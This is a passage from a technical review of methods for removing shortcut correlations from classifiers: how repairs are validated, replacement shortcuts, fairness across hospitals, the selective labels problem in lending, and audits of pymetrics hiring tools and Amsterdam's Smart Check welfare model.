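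The false alarms did little harm because they only gave extra weight to some ordinary images. But the gain was uneven. Accuracy for landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% using true labels.

The result comes from one dataset, one training run and one blur size. Blurring also suits Waterbirds unusually well, because it removes fine details of the bird and leaves the color of the background. If the shortcut were a fine texture, such as a scanner's noise, blurring would remove the shortcut, and the answers for ordinary cases might flip instead. The method needs tests on shortcuts of that kind before anyone relies on it.

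### Group labels return when engineers choose a model

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose the final model. Engineers cannot determine from the training data how large each adjustment should be, how strong a penalty to use or when to stop training, so they train many versions and keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. If they judge by average accuracy, they will tend to keep a version that uses the shortcut, because the shortcut raises the average.

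Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method. They then chose the best version either by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation set, or by average accuracy, which does not. These are the resulting worst-group test accuracies, averaged over the four datasets:

| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
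|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting by correct label only | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Ordinary training (ERM) with group labels used only to choose the model (73.5%) beat group DRO with group labels for every training case but none for choosing the model (65.6%). An organization that can get only a few group labels should therefore use them for validation first. However, choosing by worst-group accuracy does not guarantee a good ERM network. Networks that Sagawa and colleagues chose this way reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, compared with 85.5% and 79.7% for Idrissi and colleagues.

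Liu and colleagues found the same dependence in JTT. When they chose its settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, which eliminated the gain. But they did not need many labels. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%, though it fell to 76.0% with about 60 images. On CelebA, 993 images were enough.

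Those figures depend on what the validation set contains. The Waterbirds validation set has deliberately balanced backgrounds, so 119 images from it include about 13 waterbirds on land, whereas 119 random training images would include one or two.

Some newer methods also try to avoid labels at this stage. Garg and colleagues repeatedly divide cases into those a network gets right and those it gets wrong, and use the lowest accuracy among the guessed groups to estimate worst-group accuracy. They report that the estimate closely tracks the true figure on their benchmarks. It can fail if the guessed groups miss the group that actually has the lowest accuracy, and nobody would notice the failure without labels.

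Whatever method the engineers use, they need a separate set of labeled cases for the final test. If they pick the best of 50 versions by its score on one validation set, that version will look better than it is, because its high score is partly due to chance. Chance also exaggerates the errors of the worst-scoring group when many groups are compared.

### A comparison with very few exceptions

Most of these results come from datasets with plenty of labeled exceptions for choosing a model. Delzer and Bender tested repairs under harsher conditions. They used five image tasks, four of them in two versions, which made nine datasets:

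| Task | Planted or natural shortcut |
|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling or not | Darkness of a watermark |
| Blond or not | Gender |
| Tumor or healthy tissue | Color tint that differs between two hospitals |
| Growing or resting ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Each dataset except the follicles had 800 training and 200 validation images. A group of exceptions had only eight training and two validation images. The researchers trained one biased network per dataset and applied every repair to that network.

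Besides DFR and group DRO, they tested two methods that look for the direction in the network's features that carries the attribute, much like the erasure methods in an earlier section. P-ClArC projects the direction out. RR-ClArC retrains the network with an added penalty on how strongly its score s responds to that direction v:

$$\text{loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda\,(\nabla s \cdot v)^2$$

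The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new training images.

All the methods except CFKD need group labels. The researchers ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heat maps. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The table averages the results over datasets. Each score is the mean accuracy of the four groups:

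| Repair | True labels, nine datasets | True labels, five datasets | SpRAy labels, same five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The design puts DFR at a disadvantage. To keep the comparison even, Delzer and Bender gave it no held-out data, so on most datasets it retrained on 32 images that the network usually already classified perfectly. On the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network still made errors, DFR raised the score from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage because it started from a network that had already memorized the exceptions. The results show how these methods perform with almost no exceptions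 to learn from, which is common in medicine, but they don't contradict the better results with more data.

SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for the squares and unusable for gender. In one version of the smiling task, only 6 of the 30 images it placed in one rare group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to outline clusters by hand on charts, knowing which shortcut they were looking for. An auditor without that knowledge would probably do worse. In two tasks, SpRAy sorted images by something other than the known shortcut, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images. That could be useful in an open-ended search, but it does not supply the labels needed to repair the known shortcut.

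### Choosing settings with two validation cases

If a rare group has two validation images, measured accuracy in that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and each image moves the four-group average by 12.5 points. A network that is right for 40% of such cases has a 16% chance of getting both images right, so among 50 equally poor versions, about eight would have a perfect score in that group. The more versions the engineers try, the more likely they are to choose a poor one with a perfect score.

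Delzer and Bender found several cases in which validation did not identify the version that did best in testing. On the smiling task, RR-ClArC reached 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with SpRAy labels. One of its top 20 versions with SpRAy labels would have done about as well as the best version with true labels, but a different one was selected because validation images were mislabeled. On one version of the blond-hair task, P-ClArC scored best at one layer in validation and at a different layer in testing.

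Group DRO was more consistent, probably because it has fewer settings to tune. When exceptions are scarce, a simple method with standard settings may be safer than a stronger method that needs extensive tuning. Collecting more exceptions for validation would be better still, since with even 50 per group, each example would change the group's accuracy by only 2 points instead of 50.

### Creating new exceptions with CFKD

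CFKD had the best score on six of the nine datasets. Bender, one of the study's two authors, devised it with other colleagues in 2023. It works as follows:

1. An image generator changes each image slightly until the biased network changes its answer.
2. A teacher decides whether the correct label really changed.
3. If it did not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
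4. The engineers retrain the network, in this study only its last layer.

If the network relies on a watermark to detect smiles, for example, the generator may darken the watermark and leave the mouth unchanged. The teacher still labels the face "not smiling", so the image becomes a new exception to the shortcut. This method can work even when the original data contain no exceptions.

In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a second network, which they had trained on data with equal numbers from every group. Although CFKD itself used no group labels, its teacher's balanced training data, which none of the other methods received, probably explains part of its lead. An expert could provide the same knowledge, but the study generated four altered images for each original, so the expert would have to make about 4,000 judgments for a dataset of 1,000 images.

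CFKD also failed to raise the score on one version of the tumor task, leaving it at 75.4%. The altered images looked plausible, and the researchers could not explain the failure. An independent comparison with human teachers would better show whether CFKD deserves its rank.

### Whether the gains carry over to tabular data

Almost all of this evidence concerns images and text, while classifiers in lending and hiring often use tabular data. Delzer and Bender say it is uncertain whether their results apply to tabular data. Engineers can apply subsampling and reweighting to any type of data and model, but they may not see the same gains.

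Some encouraging evidence comes from tabular foundation models, which are networks already trained on many tables. One of them, TabPFN, predicts a new case's label by comparing the case with labeled ones and taking a weighted combination of their labels. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated data in which two large groups made up 90% of the training cases. TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% over the groups but was only about 31% in the worst one.

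To repair this, the researchers clustered the cases within each correct label and applied group DRO, using the clusters as groups. They changed only the 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model's total) that control how much weight each labeled case receives. In the simulation, for a typical case from a small group, labeled cases from the same group received 23% of the weight before the repair and 56% after it.

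On five real benchmarks, the method achieved higher average worst-group accuracy than the original model and other methods that use no group labels. It used no true group labels for training or model selection. Group DRO can therefore help with tabular data, at least on average and with this kind of model. But the study concerns changes in group sizes in general, so it does not show that the method removes a particular demographic shortcut, such as a lender's use of neighborhood as a proxy for race.

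## Checking a repaired classifier in new conditions

A repair can raise worst-group accuracy on one test set while making results worse for other groups, replacing one shortcut with another, or working only on data like the training data. The first checks below need only the original test data. In this section, a group means all cases with the same attribute value, unless the text also splits them by correct label.

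| Check | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| Compare every group before and after the repair | Leveling down |
| Test reliance on other attributes | A replacement shortcut |
| Test at a new site | A repair that works only at the original site |
| Compare models on parts of the new site's data | An average that hides a reversal |
| Change the makeup of the worst group | A repair that works only for the kinds of cases in training |

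### Leveling down

Engineers can close a gap by improving results for the worse-off group or by worsening them for the better-off group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to what they call leveling down, where one group's loss does nothing to help the other. They trace it to fairness measures that record only the difference between groups. Here are three hypothetical repairs of a cancer classifier:

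| Version | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Repair 1 | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| Repair 2 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Repair 3 | 65% | 65% | 0 |

Repairs 2 and 3 tie for the smallest gap. But repair 2 misses 200 more cancers per 1,000 cancer patients in group A and finds no more in group B, while repair 3 misses more in both groups. Comparing the lowest sensitivity in either group correctly ranks repair 1 first, but it misses the harm repair 2 does to group A, because the lowest sensitivity is 70% both before and after that repair. An auditor should therefore report every group's sensitivity before and after the repair, using the same test cases. The report should also include false positive rates, since simply lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but produces more false positives.

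Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate in every group instead of equal rates. With a minimum sensitivity of 80%, only repair 1 passes. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and a classifier may not be able to reach it for a group whose cases are harder to judge.

### Replacement shortcuts

Most tests of repairs involve a single known shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck). The object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches 95% of the time, independently of the background, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of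 the training images.

The researchers repaired networks using labels for the background, the object or both. The accuracies below are calculated from the gaps they report. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Method | Labels used in training | Average | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
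| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| DFR | Background | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |

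Whenever a method had labels for only one cue, its accuracy rose on images where that cue was misleading and fell on images where the other cue was misleading. This is probably because balancing the data by background, for example, makes the background useless for predicting the label, but the object still matches the label 95% of the time.

An auditor with only background labels would miss that the repair replaced one shortcut with another. On test images with the same correlations as in training, group DRO raises accuracy from about 80% to 89% where the background misleads, but lowers it from about 84% to 68% where the object misleads. Measuring that drop requires object labels. The auditor couldn't detect the replacement from accuracy where both cues mislead either, because it rose in every row.

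Subsampling with both labels is also an example of leveling down. It kept only about 1% of the training images, and average accuracy fell to 71.1%. Domain-independent training, which used the same labels, averaged 89.0% and stayed above 86% wherever either or both cues were misleading. Most of subsampling's losses were therefore unnecessary.

Guessing the labels did not solve the problem. After one pass through the data, the ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. JTT builds its list of exceptions from such a network's errors. When the researchers built the list after one pass, JTT reduced reliance on the background but slightly increased reliance on the object. When they built it after two passes, reliance on the object fell and reliance on the background rose.

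UrbanCars is artificial, but Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many of its training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered one network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. In a separate test of repairs, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points for a network with ordinary training, and by 36 points for one with training meant to reduce reliance on texture.

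The researchers' own method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combines the layers. On UrbanCars, its accuracy averaged 96.7% and stayed above 90% when one or both cues were misleading. The method needs no group labels, but someone must know every shortcut and how to alter it. After any repair, an auditor should therefore repeat the reliance tests for every attribute on the list and search the repaired classifier's errors for shortcuts that aren't on it.

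### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether a repair that works at one hospital also works at others. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from the Boston dataset MIMIC-CXR, using ordinary training and five alternatives, most of them designed to remove shortcuts or balance groups. They measured how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups, first on the Boston data and then on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

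Several repairs nearly closed the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUROC, although networks with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but networks with smaller gaps in Boston did not consistently have smaller gaps elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98 (fluid around the lungs, by age) to −0.50 (collapsed lung, by sex and race). It was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three.

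To find out why a gap changes, the researchers compare how much each group's error rate changes:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{old}} + (\text{change in group 1} - \text{change in group 2})$$

For example, a network trained at Stanford to recognize healthy X-rays wrongly cleared sick women and sick men there at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Testing only at Stanford would not have revealed the larger gap.

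The researchers also looked for the best way to choose a network using only data from the original hospital. On average, networks whose features revealed the least about patients' demographics had smaller gaps at other hospitals than networks with the smallest gaps at the original hospital. The best training method was DANN, which trains a second network to predict the demographic attribute from the main network's features and trains the main network to make that prediction fail.

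This may be because a network with little information about age can't depend much on age anywhere, while a network with a small gap at the hospital where it was trained may have errors that cancel out only for that hospital's mix of patients. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper's p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, are far too small to come from 42 comparisons and seem to treat bootstrap resamples as new data. The paper also measured encoding only linearly, so the chosen networks may still encode the attributes nonlinearly.

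Yang and colleagues chose a new decision threshold for each dataset, so their results don't show what happens when a hospital keeps the developer's threshold. The effect can be large. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that the models it reviewed lost up to 24% in specificity at outside sites, although sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%. A hospital should test the classifier on its own patients, with the threshold it intends to use.

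### Below the new site's average

A good average at the new site can still hide a large set of patients for whom a different model would have been better. In this hypothetical example, the new site has 1,000 patients:

| Model | Accuracy at the original site | New site, all patients | New site, 600 patients | New site, other 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85.6% | 96% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 81.0% | 85% | 75% |
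| 3 | 85% | 77.0% | 75% | 80% |

Model 1 has the best average at both sites but is the worst of the three for 400 patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduce a method called OODSelect that searches for such reversals without group labels:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the original data and measure each one's accuracy there.
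2. Record which new cases each model gets right.
3. Choose a number of cases, S, and search for the set s of that size in which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on the original data:

$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{original}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(s)\right) \quad \text{with } |s| = S$$

4. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

There are too many possible sets to try each one, so the search gives every case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually.

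For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on MIMIC-CXR was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest. In a collection of drawings and photographs, by contrast, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the new images.

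This is the source of a claim by Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The paper's measure is weaker. It counts a set if the correlation is below −0.3, which means that models that are better on average tend to do worse on that set, but the best one is not necessarily the worst there.

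The reversals are unlikely to be an accident of the search, since they also appeared in models with different architectures from those used to find them. Random sets showed no reversal, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversals. A spurious correlation could cause them, but so could other factors, such as differences in labeling. If two hospitals label borderline scans differently, a model that learns the first hospital's practice more precisely could score worse at the second.

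Few hospitals could train hundreds of models to run this search. But a hospital choosing among three products can compare their performance for each diagnosis, scanner and patient group, instead of buying the one with the best average.

### Changes within a group

Group labels can also hide a change in who belongs to the group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changed only the smallest group in CelebA, blond men. They trained on those without glasses and tested on those with glasses. These are the worst-group accuracies:

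| Method | Original CelebA | Changed CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| DFR, using training images | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE, which starts from balanced data and gradually adds more | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| The researchers' method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

Average accuracy for group DRO fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%. Hair color may be harder to judge in the pictures with glasses, which could explain part of the worst group's drop. This can't be ruled out, because the study did not test networks trained on similar pictures. Even so, a repaired network can fail on members of a rare group who differ from the few in its training data.

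The effect was much smaller on Waterbirds, where the researchers trained on waterfowl over land and tested on seabirds over land. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by about 2 points, from 94.1% to 91.7%. The 94.1% figure uses corrected labels, because the original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With the original labels, the starting figure was 90.6%, which made accuracy appear to rise.

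The method extends group DRO by shifting each training case's internal features in the direction that most increases the loss, then training on the result. The largest allowed shift is ε/√n for a group with n training cases, so it is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The method helped on CelebA but still left an 18-point drop.

An auditor can run a simple version of this check by splitting the worst-performing group by another recorded trait, such as age or scanner. If the training data has no cases of one kind, the auditor needs to collect some of those cases before relying on the group's overall score.

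### What to monitor in use

A classifier can pass all these checks and still fail later, as patients, equipment and recording habits change. (Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare classifier, covered in the next section, is a case where a repair did not hold up in use.) Yang and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of overall performance, performance in each group and clinical outcomes. Some useful statistics are available immediately, while others require true outcomes:

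| Statistic for each group | Outcomes needed | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases, and share of cases with no group label | No | Different people, or different recording habits |
| Distribution of scores, and rate of yes decisions | No | Different cases, or a shift in scores |
| How often a known artifact appears | No | A known shortcut may mislead more often |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | Yes | The threshold may no longer suit the group |
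| AUROC | Yes | The classifier may rank the group's cases worse |
| Calibration | Yes | The same score may now mean a different risk |

Repeated testing also adds false alarms. An organization that tests 20 statistics every month at the 5% level should expect about 12 a year even if nothing changes.

Delayed outcomes can create a false gap between groups. Suppose 1% of a lender's remaining borrowers default each month in both groups, but group A's loans are 24 months old and group B's are 6 months old. About 21% of group A's loans have defaulted so far, compared with 6% of group B's. The lender should compare the groups at the same loan age, for example by the share of loans that default within six months of being issued.

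### When outcomes are known only for approved applicants

Waiting doesn't help if the outcome never appears. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, a situation known as the selective labels problem. In this hypothetical example, the lender can observe only the rows marked "yes":

| | Group A | Group B | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
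| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 800 | No |
| Approved | 800 | 500 | Yes |
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 450 | Yes |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Sensitivity among the approved | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 56% | No |

Sensitivity here means the lender's approval rate among applicants who would repay. The lender's records show equal repayment rates and equal sensitivity for the two groups, although it rejects 350 applicants from group B who would have repaid and only 80 from group A. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that the sensitivity gap among approved applicants is always zero, because everyone in that calculation was approved and sensitivity is therefore 100% for both groups.

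The lender can compare approval rates without knowing who would have repaid, and the gap between 80% in group A and 50% in group B is a warning. But it doesn't prove that the classifier treats creditworthy applicants unequally. If none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, true sensitivity would be 100% in both groups. If all of them would have, it would be 78% in group A and 47% in group B. The lender's records don't show where the true values fall within these ranges.

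*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes one remedy, which is to predict the missing outcomes. Lenders call this reject inference. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of rejected applicants in each group would have repaid. That is correct for group A, but in group B 70% would have repaid. The lender would estimate sensitivity in group B as 450 out of 650, or 69%, and the gap would appear to be 21 points instead of 34. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated repayment rate equals its rejection rate times the average prediction error among its rejected applicants. The same average prediction error therefore distorts the estimated repayment rate more in the group that the lender rejects more often.

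The lender could also give more weight to approved applicants who resemble rejected ones. This is unreliable if the lender approved very few such applicants, and impossible if it approved none.

The most dependable remedy is to approve a random sample of the people the classifier would reject. If the lender approved 100 of group B's 500 rejected applicants and 70 repaid, it would estimate the group's sensitivity at 56%, with a range of about 53% to 60%, but it would also have made 30 bad loans.

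### When to repeat the reliance tests

Monitoring can show that results have changed, but not whether the cause is a new shortcut or an old one that has become more harmful. A classifier whose settings never change can still become less accurate when a hospital replaces its scanners, because the correlation it learned may no longer hold.

An organization should repeat the reliance tests after it retrains the classifier, changes an input or a preprocessing step, or starts using the classifier at a new site. It should also do so when a group's scores or error rates change by more than chance would explain. Changing the threshold doesn't affect the scores, so the score differences from earlier paired tests still apply, but the organization should recalculate the error rates and flip rates.

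Paired tests are the easiest to repeat, because an organization can run a fixed set of edited cases on every new version. The organization should replace some cases from time to time, because if engineers keep adjusting the classifier until it passes the same set, the test will eventually show only that the classifier handles those cases.

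## Audits of classifiers in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from research datasets, which already include group labels and correct answers. Auditors of classifiers in use rarely have both. In this section, a group is all the cases that share an attribute value.

### Hiring tools from one vendor

Pymetrics screened job applicants for employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role being filled from that of random people in its database. The classifier recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Employers made the final decision, but with about 2,400 applications per position on average, they were unlikely to consider anyone without a recommendation.

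For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues from Stanford and two other universities obtained Pymetrics's records for December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto it.

The group labels came from the applicants, 40.2% of whom stated their race. Some of the rest could not, because each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data. The records contained no names, so the researchers could not have inferred race from surnames.

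The researchers compared recommendation rates using impact ratios, the main measure in New York City's hiring audits. Following US federal guidance, they counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They corrected for the number of positions tested and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

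| | Black | Asian | Hispanic or Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio from the pooled rates | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Every group passes the 0.8 test when all positions are pooled, as pymetrics' researchers had reported earlier. But the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black candidates, and 30.7% of Black candidates applied to at least one of them. For Asian candidates, the figures were 14.7% and 18.5%.

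### How pooling hides a gap

Pooling can hide a gap if groups apply to different jobs. In this hypothetical example, a vendor screens for two positions, which could equally be two employers:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Position 2 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 0.78 |
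| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 1 |

Black applicants are recommended less often than White applicants for both positions, but their pooled rate is higher because most of them applied to the position with the higher recommendation rate. The pooled ratio for White applicants is 0.81, so the vendor passes for both groups.

Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for Stanford HAI, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

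The pymetrics figures show how much pooling can conceal. If Black candidates for the 82 positions had been recommended at the rate of each position's most recommended group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, a gap of about 29 percentage points. Averaged over all applications from Black candidates, this shortfall is 7.5 points, more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between White and Black applicants. Part of the difference between 7.5 and 5.8 is because the most recommended group at a position was not always White. The rest must come from offsetting effects like those in the two examples.

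Pooling positions by occupation also hides gaps. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, although 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend testing each position separately. They note that the sample calculation in New York City's rules for Local Law 144 appears to merge data from different employers.

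### What the hiring audit could not determine

Pymetrics had said that it removed bias from each model before use. In a study it funded, outside researchers confirmed that the seven models they inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. This is compatible with the new results, because the constraint holds for the people in the training data, who may differ from a position's real applicants.

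The audit found gaps between groups but did not establish their cause. The training method gives reason to suspect a demographic shortcut, because the positive cases were an employer's current staff and the negative cases came from elsewhere. If the staff were mostly of one race, any racial differences in how people play the games could have helped the classifier tell the two sets apart. The study did not test this. It also had no data on how well anyone would have done the job, so it could not calculate error rates or determine whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well.

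The missing race labels add further uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, since they could not count applicants who did not state their race or test positions where too few applicants did. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6%, because the untested positions may differ from the tested ones.

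The paper does not support the claim in the researchers' summary that the tools "increase racial bias", because the study has no comparison with how the same employers would have chosen applicants without them.

Measuring how often people were rejected from every position they applied for did not require group labels. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days and 42 of its models served more than one company. The widely quoted finding that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all of them is less reliable, because only 522 people applied to exactly ten.

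The data agreement gave pymetrics the right to start fixing any problems before publication and to have the paper describe those efforts, but the paper's discussion mentions no such efforts. The agreement ended on December 31, 2025, and required the researchers to delete the data within a day of that date. Anyone who wants to check the results will need new access from pymetrics, which another company acquired in 2022.

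### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's city government built Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate, a choice caseworkers had made until then. The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, but a flag did not mean rejection. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postal codes. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had objected to the use of age, and in March 2022 it called for an end to the project.

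The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. The labels were caseworkers' judgments, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested the code and documents in January 2023, and the city released them promptly. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data. Staff returned counts of right and wrong decisions for each group. The city had the group labels, including sex, nationality and parenthood, which the model did not use. This arrangement allows an outside audit without the release of sensitive data, but the journalists had to trust the city's counts. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own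 earlier results.

### The first model and its repair

The city focused on the false positive share, its term for the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Calculating this measure also requires true outcomes only for the people the model flags. The table compares it with other measures for the original model. The sensitivity figures are calculated from the other rates.

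| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other nationalities |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Sensitivity | 44% | 59% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants without Dutch citizenship than of Dutch citizens, but its flags on Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrong. Both can be true because a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants were recorded as worth investigating (about 60%, compared with 47% of Dutch citizens). In a test on recent applications, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

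The city then reweighted the training data. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. Like the balancing methods described earlier, this makes proxies for nationality less useful for prediction.

On the test data, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that gap grew. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also widened. If the true rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier cannot equalize the false positive rate, the sensitivity and the share of wrong flags all at once. This established result does not imply that narrowing one gap must widen another, so Lighthouse Reports overstates it in describing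 such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

### The live pilot and the city's decision

In 2023, the city used the repaired model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

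The extra flags probably came from a threshold that was too low, because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal is harder to explain, but the reweighting may have overcorrected or the applicants may have changed.

Chance may also have contributed. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it would be 18.3%, and the difference of 3.3 points would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative difference would be statistically significant.

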